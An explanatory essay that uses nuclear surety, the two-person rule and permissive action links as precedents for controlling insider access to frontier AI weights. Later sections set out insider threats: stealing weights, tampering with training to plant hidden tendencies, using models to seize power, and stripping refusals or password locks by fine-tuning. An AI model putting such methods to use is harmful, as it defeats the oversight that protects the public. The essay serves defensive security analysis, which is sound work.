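# Two-person rules and nuclear surety as precedents for controlling access to frontier AI

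## What nuclear surety is and what an AI company has to guard

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, which the United States manages as one system. Its best-known part is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present for an operation. The system also includes coded locks on the weapons, screening of the people who handle them, and outside inspection. Banks similarly have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, now hold something that a single employee could badly misuse, and these older arrangements are an obvious place to look for safeguards.

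Nuclear weapons and frontier AI pose broadly the same security problem. Authorized people must be able to use the asset, but none of them should be able to misuse it alone. Stronger perimeter security does little against insiders, who already have legitimate access and could misuse it. An insider could be anyone from an engineer to the chief executive.

### Always and never

After the Second World War, US policymakers decided to rely on nuclear weapons as a deterrent. They wanted assurance that the weapons would always work if the president called on them and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, takes its title from these two assurances.

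Either half would be easy on its own. A country could come close to "never" by keeping its weapons in pieces, and the United States more or less did this in the early years. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the fissile core in a separate capsule, which crews inserted only in preparation for war. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, describes this control as absolute in every conceivable situation except a deliberate unauthorized act. Even someone attempting such an act had to get the capsule from the civilian who held it. The arrangement was slow, but the military services accepted that because they expected long warning of an attack.

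Nuclear weapon safety at first depended on keeping the core, which came in a removable capsule, out of the bomb. In the later 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, began keeping some aircraft on the ground fueled, loaded and ready around the clock, with the capsules already inside the bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of this only when the insertion mechanism gave trouble. From 1957 a new generation of weapons came with the core sealed inside at the factory. This greatly improved readiness, but engineers now had to show that a complete weapon was very unlikely to go off in a crash or a fire.

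Measures to ensure that a weapon "never" detonates without authorization have also made weapons less able to "always" work when needed. During the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, weapon scientists realized that their safety tests of boosted designs, the type used in the new B28 bomb, had not covered the worst case, and that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point might produce some nuclear yield. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, recount that production and delivery slowed drastically and that the Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The bomb was in effect grounded until the designers switched to a safer version.

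The W47, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had a worse history. To keep it safe in an accident, its designers folded a wire into the hollow core, and a small motor was supposed to pull the wire out during arming. In storage the wire grew brittle and could snap or stick, leaving a dud. By one estimate, half to three-quarters of the warheads would have failed. Miller and colleagues list the W47 among the designs that needed further nuclear tests after deployment to fix them. Because a dud looks the same as a working warhead, a safeguard of this kind can disable the weapon for years without anyone noticing.

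The same tension appears in the chain of command. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, describes pre-delegation, under which presidents from Eisenhower to Ford gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances. This was meant to stop an enemy from disabling the arsenal by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. It could work only if no coded lock stood in the commander's way and everyone further down would accept the commander's order as genuine. But a commander with that power could also order a launch without justification. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, strict civilian control, which conflicts with the other two.

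Warhead design, at least, has an explicit order of priority. In the military requirements that Miller and colleagues describe, nuclear safety comes first and operational reliability fourth, after size and weight and the risk of scattering plutonium. When two requirements conflict, designers meet the higher-ranked one and compromise the other as little as possible.

### Surety and its four standards

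The concerns that make up surety emerged one at a time. Stevens explains that reliability came first because in the 1940s there was fissile material for only a few weapons and each had to work. Accident safety became pressing with the sealed designs. Use control became a serious concern in the late 1950s, when the United States began to place weapons with allied forces in Europe. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing and producing the weapons, adopted the word "surety" later, in 1984, to replace "safety" in the title of an annual report to the president.

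In nuclear surety, safety deals with accidents, and security deals with theft, tampering and loss of custody. Use control deals with someone who has already reached the weapon and wants to set it off, through measures that permit authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. Engineers put numerical limits on the chance of an accidental detonation, but Stevens holds that they cannot assign a meaningful probability to scenarios of deliberate misuse, because it would depend on who is trying. An AI company faces the same problem if it wants to know how likely its own staff are to betray it.

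The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department, gives the current definition of surety. Surety covers the measures that prevent weapon incidents, unauthorized detonation and "degradation of weapon effectiveness". The last item brings the "always" half into the definition, so a safeguard that ruins the weapon is a failure of surety. The instruction also requires anyone making a decision about safety, security or control to consider its effect on the other two.

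Under the instruction, the department must maintain positive measures, meaning design features, procedures or other safeguards that interrupt a path to an accident or unauthorized act. In plain words, the four surety standards require these measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate arming, launch or release of a weapon, or the preparatory steps, except under war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
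3. the same steps by inadvertence, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release.

Stevens points out in a commentary on the original text that the second standard can be breached without an explosion. A crew breaches it by arming a bomb without orders. The safeguard therefore applies several steps before the harm, which matters for anyone who wants to borrow the idea.

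The first three standards read today almost as they did in 1960. The fourth was much vaguer for most of that time. In 1960 it required positive measures to ensure "adequate security", and the Department of Defense directive in force until the rewrite, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), still used that phrase. Stevens writes that people took it to mean fences, badges and other ways to delay physical access. The groups that studied the safety of each weapon system left inspectors to judge whether these measures were good enough.

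The change came in December 2024. In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, senior acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The department acted because it was replacing Cold War equipment with digital systems, which introduced cyber vulnerabilities. The new fourth standard lists the acts it is meant to stop, and it covers people who reach a weapon system through its software, firmware or hardware as well as those who physically break in.

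The glossary of the same instruction still defines unauthorized access as "close physical proximity" to a weapon, which doesn't describe an intrusion over a network. The new wording also did not bind anyone immediately, because changes to the standards take effect only after the Department of Defense and the military services publish the detailed rules that implement them. Nuclear weapons are physical objects, and their custodians took more than sixty years to write digital access into their basic standards, whereas an AI company has to start with digital access.

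In nuclear surety, the Department of Defense uses "prevent" to mean minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not occur. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) contains much the same caution about its own standards. It would be odd to require an AI company to guarantee prevention when neither department does.

### What an AI company holds

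A large language model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Software sets these weights through training, starting from roughly random values. It uses the current weights to predict what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this process for weeks or months.

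Training at this scale produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a usable product. The company then fine-tunes the model, training its weights further for a much shorter time on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond as an assistant and to refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon. It can also remove those refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

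To run a model, someone loads the weights onto chips and feeds in text. Customers of a closed model do this at a distance: they send text to the company's servers and get text back, and the weights never leave. Around the model the company usually places further safeguards, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, and monitoring of accounts. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For those models theft is not an issue.)

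Staff inside the company work with models that the public has not seen, sometimes months before release. They also keep versions without the public safeguards, because researchers can't learn much about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to try.

Access varies by company but generally depends on a person's job. The engineers who run the storage and servers can reach the weights, because the machines have to load them. Researchers start training runs and edit the data and code that go into them. A far larger group, often most of the staff, can query internal models. Administrators set everyone else's permissions, and software agents that work under an employee's account can generally do whatever the account allows. A chief executive may have no technical permissions and still be able to tell an administrator to grant them.

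A warhead may lie dormant for decades, so a slow and burdensome procedure for using it causes little disruption on an ordinary day. An AI company's models, however, are in constant use. For the company, "always" means that thousands of people can use the models to do their jobs every day, and requiring a second person to approve every question to a model would bring that work to a halt.

### Three things an insider could do

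The first is to copy the weights. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the theft of a weapon, but copying weights leaves the original in place and working, so nothing is missing afterward. Anyone with the copy and enough computing power can run it, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and pass it on, and the company cannot recall it.

An insider could instead tamper with a model's training data, training code or weights so that the model behaves differently from how the company believes it does. The change might weaken the model's refusals or give it a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. The Department of Energy guards against the same danger in nuclear weapons with a program to assure that no one has subverted their components, and it lists "denial of authorized use" among the harms. The defect may stay hidden until it matters, as with the brittle wire in the W47.

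The third possibility is that an insider uses a model, through access the company has properly granted, for an illegitimate end such as fraud, sabotage or the seizure of power. Encrypted storage and careful review of training code don't prevent this, because the insider neither steals the model nor tampers with it. Such misuse resembles the launch without orders that the second surety standard forbids. That standard relies on a settled rule that only the president may authorize the use of a US nuclear weapon. A company has no equally clear rule about which uses of its models are legitimate, and the insider may be the person with the most say in writing one.

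Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few company leaders or officials could use advanced AI to seize power without that cooperation. This prospect is less distant in 2026 because models already work in large teams with little supervision and write most of the code at the companies that build them.

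## How the two-person rule works in nuclear custody

Nuclear custody is designed so that misusing a weapon would take more than one person. With few exceptions, nobody may work on a US nuclear weapon alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) includes this two-person rule among its twelve general safety rules. The rule applies to any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components that each military service designates. Both people must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task, and must know and understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it. Only a specific safety rule for the weapon system can authorize an exception.

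The words "incorrect or unauthorized" cover both honest mistakes and sabotage. The observer doesn't have to work out which is happening, since the response is the same. Another of the twelve rules limits the number of people performing an operation to the minimum the work needs. Bystanders would have access to the weapon without being able to check the work.

### Why presence is not enough

If a technician connects a cable to the wrong socket, only someone who knows the task can see that anything is wrong. An honest, attentive guard would just see a technician connecting a cable. A second person who doesn't know the task could still stop a crude theft but could do very little about subtle sabotage.

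The Department of Energy calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. Its *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) set out the details until the department cancelled the manual when it issued an order, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2015). The department has since reissued the order twice. The current version, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), keeps the manual's two-person requirements almost word for word. It also has a clause, not in the manual, that lets a site meet the strictest requirements by other means if a formal safety evaluation supports those means.

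Under the 2026 order, each member of a two-person team must:

- hold certification under the Human Reliability Program, the department's scheme for screening and monitoring staff;
- have authorized access to the area;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the relevant safety and security requirements;
- be in a position to detect a wrong act and take appropriate action.

Under the last requirement, each person must have the technical knowledge to recognize a wrong act, be positioned to see it, and have the means to stop it. The department's much older *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* already required that knowledge and position, so this part of the rule has been stable for decades.

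Custodians also restrict who may pair with whom. In the US, the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) bars two people who hold only interim certification from forming a team. The person controlling entry to an area may not team up with someone inside it, presumably because one person can't watch the entrance and a weapon at the same time. A visitor who doesn't qualify can enter to do a specific job but doesn't count toward the team, so a full two-person team must escort them.

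### One operation from entry to exit

Before workers can begin a job such as taking a weapon apart for maintenance, a Department of Energy plant must have completed a safety evaluation and approved written procedures for the job. Staff then verify that the workers are qualified and fit for duty, that the facility is ready, that the equipment is correct and its calibration is up to date, and that they have the current version of the procedure.

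A weapon can be kept behind a dual-lock system, which stops any one person from opening the store. No team has to be in the room while the locks protect the weapon, but once they no longer do, a two-person team must be in the area. The department calls this basic level of supervision zone coverage.

An intact weapon will detonate only after it receives particular coded signals or experiences particular physical conditions, such as the acceleration of a launch. Disassembly eventually removes that protection. For a weapon with conventional high explosive, the Department of Energy requires the stricter person-to-person coverage from that point until the explosive is back in a closed container.

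Under person-to-person coverage, no one may come within about six feet of the weapon alone. During work, both team members must be within that distance and watch every step to ensure that it is authorized and that their colleague performs it correctly. Both are responsible for doing the job safely.

For each step of the procedure, someone reads the step aloud, the team performs it, and then someone records that it is complete. One of the two workers may read only if both can move away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise, a third person must read. The order gives no reason for this rule, but it is probably there because a worker who is reading isn't watching a colleague who is within reach of exposed explosive.

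When the team pauses, its members may step back as long as nobody else is near the weapon, but they must be able to see anyone who approaches. The two-person concept also applies to test equipment designed to plug into a weapon's circuits, even when it isn't connected to one. Somebody who tampered with a tester in a storeroom could cause harm when it was later connected to a weapon, even if two attentive observers were watching.

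In the US Air Force, a team member who notices something wrong must immediately act to prevent or stop it and report it to a supervisor, regardless of seniority. Stopping safely takes preparation, because a half-dismantled weapon may be more dangerous than an intact or fully dismantled one. The Department of Energy therefore requires written procedures to identify good points for interrupting the work and to include general instructions for unexpected situations. If the weapon is in a condition that no approved procedure covers, the team must bring it to a "safe and stable" configuration with the fewest actions necessary. Work on it can't resume until the laboratory responsible for the design has issued special instructions and the plant has reviewed the change.

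In a no-lone zone, the Air Force's term for an area where nobody may be alone, staff must report a violation whenever a lone individual has had the chance to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if nothing seems to have happened. Under the Air Force's supplement for Europe, a two-person team must then inspect the components and establish that they are sound. Losing sight of a colleague is not automatically a violation, however. When more than two people are in the zone, one may use a lavatory inside it unobserved, provided the lavatory contains nothing to tamper with.

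If staff have stored a critical component improperly, the Air Force assumes that someone may have tampered with it and withdraws the component's certification unless an investigation positively rules out tampering.

The team remains responsible for the weapon until they have secured it or authorized people have relieved them, even if their shift ends first.

### Exceptions

The Air Force permits departures from the two-person concept in three situations, one of which is when the safety rules for a weapon system authorize it. Single-seat aircraft are the obvious example. The instruction bars pilots with interim certification from flying one loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may do so alone.

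An emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security also justifies departing from the rules, but the people involved have to report it. War exercises don't count as emergencies. Under the Department of Defense manual, crews in a real emergency may jettison a weapon according to set plans, but they may not use one without a valid, authenticated order or hand a US weapon to allied forces before such an order arrives.

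The remaining exception covers maintenance at underground missile launch centers. One qualified person may watch the entrance alone if staff have removed all the critical components and secured the entrance with two combination locks. No individual may know both combinations, so opening the entrance still takes two people.

Seals can also partly substitute for people, because a broken seal shows that someone may have interfered with a component in storage. But the Air Force doesn't accept seals in place of two-person control when a code that nobody can overwrite passes through the component, or when there is no procedure for taking the component out of certified use. Learning afterward that someone could have read a code may be enough if custodians can replace it, but is too late if they can't. Model weights are like the code that nobody can overwrite, because a company cannot recall a stolen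 copy.

### Keeping knowledge apart from access

Mutual observation works best when the two people know roughly the same things. If one knows of a weakness that the other doesn't, they might exploit it in a way that looks harmless even to a competent colleague.

To address this problem, the US Department of Defense prohibits anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from serving on a two-person team that may have access to a weapon. Sigmas are need-to-know categories for the government's most sensitive information about nuclear weapons, and they apply on top of an ordinary security clearance. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) lists three active ones, 14, 15 and 20. The department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) defines Sigma 14 as information about the vulnerability of US weapons to deliberate unauthorized use or to denial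 of authorized use, which means information about how someone might defeat the controls on a weapon.

Someone who knows how the controls could fail may not serve on a team that works within reach of a weapon, however trustworthy they are. This prohibition dates back to at least 2013, when a Department of Defense directive gave the services six months to comply with it. The Air Force also applies it to people with a particular assignment code, which is explained in its instruction on studies of unauthorized launch.

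The two-person provision omits Sigma 15, which covers the design and function of use control systems. The department seems to have distinguished between knowing how these systems work and knowing how they fail, though a clever engineer might work out the second from the first. But a broader exclusion would make it hard to find anyone both competent and eligible to maintain the weapons.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the people most likely to recognize an attempt to exploit a weakness can't serve as observers. The alternative, teaching every technician to watch for the weaknesses, would give dangerous knowledge to everyone who touches a weapon. At an AI company, the equivalent rule would bar engineers who look for holes in the protection of model weights from having access to the weights. A small security team might find that difficult, because the people who find the holes often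 have to fix them.

### The missile crew

The crews of US land-based missiles work under a different form of the rule, in which two people must act together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) describes two officers in a hardened underground center that controls ten missiles, the nearest of them several miles away. The officers guard the ability to launch and never touch a warhead during their shift.

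The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* reconstructs the procedure at Delta One, a Cold War launch center that is now part of a historic site. An alarm would have sounded, followed by a coded message over the speakers. The two officers would have authenticated the message, unlocked a small red safe and taken one launch key each. The commander would then have called out the codes while the deputy checked and repeated them, and both would have turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both.

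Even then, nothing would have launched without a second "vote" from another launch center or an airborne command center. Today's missile, the Minuteman III, works the same way. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article based on interviews with missile officers, Wiese explains that each crew's key turn sends one launch vote and that a launch requires votes from two separate crews. An officer who coerced a colleague would still need the agreement of another crew miles away.

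If one launch center tries to block an authorized launch, several others can override it. This is the "always" half of the always/never problem, and it gives a refusal much less force than in a maintenance bay, where a technician who objects can halt work on a weapon because a delay does little damage. If a missile officer refuses to turn a key, the launch can go ahead without that crew's vote.

The officers in a launch crew know how to authenticate an order and carry it out, but they have no say in whether the president's order is wise. Two-person control at this level protects against a rogue crew but not against a bad order that comes through the proper channel.

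### Observing, approving and jointly acting

People often use "two-person rule" for any arrangement that involves a second person, but it matters a good deal what that person does.

| What the second person does | When | What they see | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | During the act | The act itself | The act goes ahead |
| Approves | Before the act | A description of it | The act should not start |
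| Acts jointly | At the moment of the act | Their own part, and the order behind it | The act cannot happen |

Observation suits long and varied work, in which there are many ways to go wrong, but it provides no protection if the observer stops paying attention. Joint action doesn't have this weakness, because the mechanism won't work without both people. But it suits only acts that can be reduced to a single step, such as turning a key or opening a lock, and two people can turn keys together without either understanding what will follow. Approval takes the least effort of the three, since the second person can give it from anywhere in a few seconds. It is also the furthest removed from the act, so the approver has to trust that what happens next will match the request.

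Nuclear custodians use three controls in the same operation. They approve the written procedure in advance, lock the weapon in a store that no one can open alone, and watch each other while the weapon is exposed. They don't rely on approval alone for any work on an exposed weapon.

### What a faithful copy would need

An organization that wanted to copy the rule for some other asset would need most of the following:

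1. Two different people take part, and neither can do the other's part.
2. Each holds current authorization for this particular task.
3. Each understands the task well enough to recognize a wrong step.
4. Each sees the operation itself while it is happening.
5. Each has the power and the duty to stop it, and there is a safe state to stop in.
6. The rule covers the asset whenever someone could reach it, including in storage, along with any tools that connect to it.
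7. An opportunity for one person to act alone counts as a violation, and custodians treat the asset as suspect until they have checked it.
8. People who know how to defeat the controls do not have access to the asset.
9. Exceptions are narrow, exist in writing beforehand, and lead to a report.

An ordinary software approval meets rather few of these. Typically an engineer requests permission to open a restricted system and types a line explaining why. A colleague gets a notification and clicks "approve", and the system lets the engineer in. Software can enforce the first two items very well: it can refuse to proceed without a click from a second authorized account, and it doesn't get tired or make exceptions for friends. (A second account is still not quite the same thing as a second person.)

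It does badly on the next three. The colleague may be a manager who has never done the task and approves a dozen such requests a day. The manager sees only the typed explanation and is doing something else by the time the engineer runs the first command. The permission may last for hours. If the engineer then does something different from what the request described, nobody is in a position to notice or interrupt. The system will probably keep a log, but a log, like a seal, reveals a breach only afterward. That is of limited help once someone has copied the whole asset, just as a broken seal is of limited help when nobody can replace the code it protected.

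Code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it takes effect, comes closer. The reviewer usually understands the work, sees the exact change and can reject it, and the system can block any version the reviewer didn't approve. Nuclear custody has no equivalent of that last safeguard, because no machine can guarantee that a technician will follow the written procedure. But the code reviewer sees only the code, not what it does when it runs.

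A company could copy the nuclear rule more fully by having a second engineer watch the whole session live, with the ability to end it. Every session would then take two skilled people's time, as every operation on an exposed weapon does. That may be reasonable for the few occasions when someone needs direct access to a model's weights, but not for everyday use of the model.

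## Permissive action links and the separation of possession from use

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in a nuclear weapon that must receive the right code before anyone can arm the weapon. The two-person rule depends on people who are present and paying attention, but a PAL also protects the weapon when nobody is watching it. The people who guard the weapon normally don't have the code, so they possess the weapon but can't use it, and neither can anyone who takes it from them.

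### Token custody in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Western Europe. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody until the president released them, but the allies had the aircraft and missiles to deliver them. Some of those aircraft stood on the runway loaded with bombs. Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the bases with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew. At one base the only sign of American control over a loaded aircraft was a young sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked what the sentry would do if the pilot tried to take off without orders. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot, and Agnew advised shooting the bomb instead.

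The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, discussed the trip with General Lyman Lemnitzer in a closed session in September 1962. Holifield called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part" and worried about sabotage, espionage and "a Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. In some places the ally in effect possessed the weapons, although Congress as a whole still believed that the United States did, as the law required. Agnew had suggested putting an electronic device in each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, including Sandia, began work on it almost at once.

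A lock of this kind does not prevent theft. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, made this point in July 1961 after reading a Pentagon proposal for such devices, according to archive notes that OpEdNews reprinted. He added that a lock would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon, which is to use it.

President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as NSAM-160. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, each harder to achieve than the one before:

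1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably stop a lone individual and would deter military units from acting without orders. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that required a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one.

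The memorandum listed five programs and their costs. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the most expensive, which at about $23 million covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American units and for aircraft on carriers in European waters.

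Wiesner expected installation to finish by August 1964, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else. But *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no PAL as late as 1974. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap.

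In the memorandum, Wiesner also offered the reassurance that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked and, if circumstances demanded it, give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. Doing so would leave both readiness and control as they were before the device was installed. The device therefore separates possession from use only if someone keeps the code away from the custodian.

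### What the device does

In outline, a PAL interrupts the circuits that prepare a weapon for arming. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it with, or after, a valid order to use the weapon. Once the crew enters the code, the circuits can work, but the weapon will not detonate until the conditions set by its other safety devices are also met. Different codes unlock different groups of weapons, so releasing one code need not unlock the whole arsenal. Other codes let custodians test a lock, relock it or change its code.

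Recent PAL codes are six or twelve digits long. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone who could try one every second would get through all of them in under twelve days. The weapon prevents this by permanently disabling itself after too many wrong codes. If it allowed ten attempts, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000 of unlocking it before it was disabled.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two related protections. Command disablement lets custodians disable critical parts of a warhead, for instance if an enemy is about to overrun the site. Active protection systems may detect tampering and disable the warhead automatically.

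Designers also place the lock deep inside the weapon, so that reaching it means taking the weapon apart and rebuilding it. One designer compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Bellovin, a computer security researcher who pieced together the history of PALs from public documents, found that the early models were difficult but possible to bypass and that the newest apparently cannot be bypassed. Bellovin has never held a security clearance and acknowledges not knowing how the devices work.

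According to the 1996 manual, PALs only "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) counts the theft of a weapon as deliberate unauthorized use, whether or not the thief can set it off. It also requires measures to help recover stolen weapons, as well as checks that nobody has altered the use control devices on weapons in the stockpile. So custodians treat the lock as a way to gain time to recover the weapon, and they don't assume that the lock itself is sound.

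The Department of Energy's August 2026 order on weapon surety directs researchers to go further and pursue technologies that would make unauthorized use of US weapons "impossible without their remanufacture". Someone who stole such a weapon would have the materials for a bomb but would need something like a weapons plant to rebuild it. The order doesn't say that today's weapons have this property, and its more detailed requirements for use control are classified.

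A PAL code is also different from an order. The card a US president carries contains codes that prove the president's identity to the Pentagon, and the unlock codes go out to the crews separately. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), a president who orders a limited strike can release a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But a president who fears losing contact has good reason to release the universal code as well, and crews could then physically launch everything they have. The separation of possession from use is therefore weakest in the middle of a nuclear crisis, and restoring it is slow. Issuing new codes often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for submarines, because some of them have to return to port first.

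### The fear of being disarmed

The US military resisted PALs for years. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that the existing arrangements were satisfactory. After reading their paper and the proposal for locks, Pender worried that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a device adopted in haste could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed, they might be unable to use their own weapons. The worry was realistic, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris.

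More surprisingly, the committee that had started the effort shared some of this concern. It wanted locks on weapons that allies could reach, but objected when the administration extended them to weapons on American ships and in purely American custody, where it thought they would only cause obstruction and delay. According to Bellovin, officers also resisted the locks because they resented the suggestion that the US military couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable.

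Wiesner answered the practical objections. He argued that the device was simple enough that it should not make the weapons less reliable. It also required no new communications links, because any real control over the weapons already required a way to send an order to fire, and a headquarters that could send the order could send a number with it.

This second answer works for a commander who intends to wait for an order, but not for one with pre-delegated authority, who could be cut off from headquarters and left unable to fire. An armed force that depends on an AI supplier's models could raise the same objection to a lock whose key the supplier holds.

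According to Bellovin, the generals eventually supported PALs because the locks gave them more freedom. They could move locked short-range nuclear weapons close to the front without giving the Soviet army a usable bomb if it captured one.

### The Minuteman code

NSAM-160 applied only to weapons assigned to NATO commands. For the Minuteman missiles in the United States, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The lock that later caused an argument was in the underground launch centers' equipment, not in the warheads. This difference is still important because crews unlock the PALs on missile warheads before the warheads go onto the missile. After that, the coded controls in the launch system, rather than the PALs, guard against an unauthorized launch.

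Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent critic of US nuclear policy, maintained that these controls were a formality for years. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) describes him asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, what McNamara had believed at the time about the locks on Minuteman. According to Blair, the secret unlock code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. As IFLScience summarizes his explanation, the Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about being able to launch quickly.

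The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the Air Force had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The Pentagon replied that it never had, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own documents. Each launch center had a panel with eight small wheels for entering a code, and a 1973 technical manual stated that "under normal conditions" these would be set to 00000000. The launch checklist in the same manual told a crew member to turn a switch beside the wheels but had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position to be replaced with a real code in wartime. The 1978 edition added a step telling the crew to insert an unlock code first.

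Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which explains the change. To save money, the command wanted fewer crews working more often, and to compensate them, it planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. Because this relaxed the two-person rule, the command needed a technical safeguard in its place. It removed the enabling code from the launch centers and fitted new panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order.

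This is strong evidence for the more important half of Blair's claim. The command's own historians recorded that the enabling code, whatever its digits, was inside the launch center until 1977. The crew therefore had both the missiles and the code, and the lock added nothing to the key turns and votes already required for a launch. The Air Force denied only the claim about the eight zeros. That denial could be literally true if the service did not regard that setting as a code, but the lock still did nothing to restrain the crews.

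NSAM-160 never covered these missiles, so the Air Force did not defy Kennedy's order by setting the lock codes to zero, as the popular version of this story claims. The story does correctly show that people who care mainly about speed can leave a lock in place and make it useless. An inspector who checked only that every launch center had an enable panel would not have detected the problem.

### Submarines

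The US Navy went without comparable locks on its submarine missiles for much longer. Allied troops had no access to the weapons and an enemy was unlikely to capture them at sea, so the original reasons for PALs hardly applied. Communication was also far harder. Signals that could reach a deeply submerged submarine carried about one bit a minute, according to Bellovin, so a twelve-digit code would take around 40 minutes to arrive.

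The Navy relied on people instead. Launching required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew, who would all hear the order over the ship's public address system. By 1997 the Navy had added a use control system. According to Blair and colleagues, the crew now authenticates the order against codes in a safe, and two senior officers then open another safe to get the key needed to fire the missiles.

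Britain's missile submarines have also gone without PALs, because Britain wants them to be able to retaliate even if an attack destroys the government in London and nobody is left to send a code. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do in that case. A launch still takes several members of the crew, but nothing outside the submarine physically prevents them from acting together.

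Much like a British submarine crew, which has everything it needs to launch its missiles on board, the engineers who run an AI company's servers already have everything they need to use the company's model. They are also much less isolated than the crew, and they can leave with a copy of the model.

### Could a company build such a lock into a model?

AI companies already let customers use a closed model without possessing it. A PAL for model weights would have to do the reverse, letting engineers store and move the weights without being able to run them. PALs achieve this for warheads under conditions that model weights only partly meet.

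A permissive action link (PAL) protects a physical object. Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use of an asset must take, and block it. In a warhead, that path runs through the arming circuits, and designers can bury a lock there because the weapon cannot work without them. A file of model weights has no circuits, so the obvious substitute is encryption, which makes the file unreadable without the key. For weights in storage, this is arguably better than a PAL, because a long enough key is safe against guessing even with unlimited attempts. But the weights must be decrypted to run, and anyone who copies them then has an unlocked model. Chips that keep the decrypted weights out of an administrator's reach would reduce this risk.

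A company could also try to lock the model by training it to give useful answers only after a password. This would be a weak safeguard against someone who had the weights, because fine-tuning could probably remove the password requirement as easily as it removes refusals.

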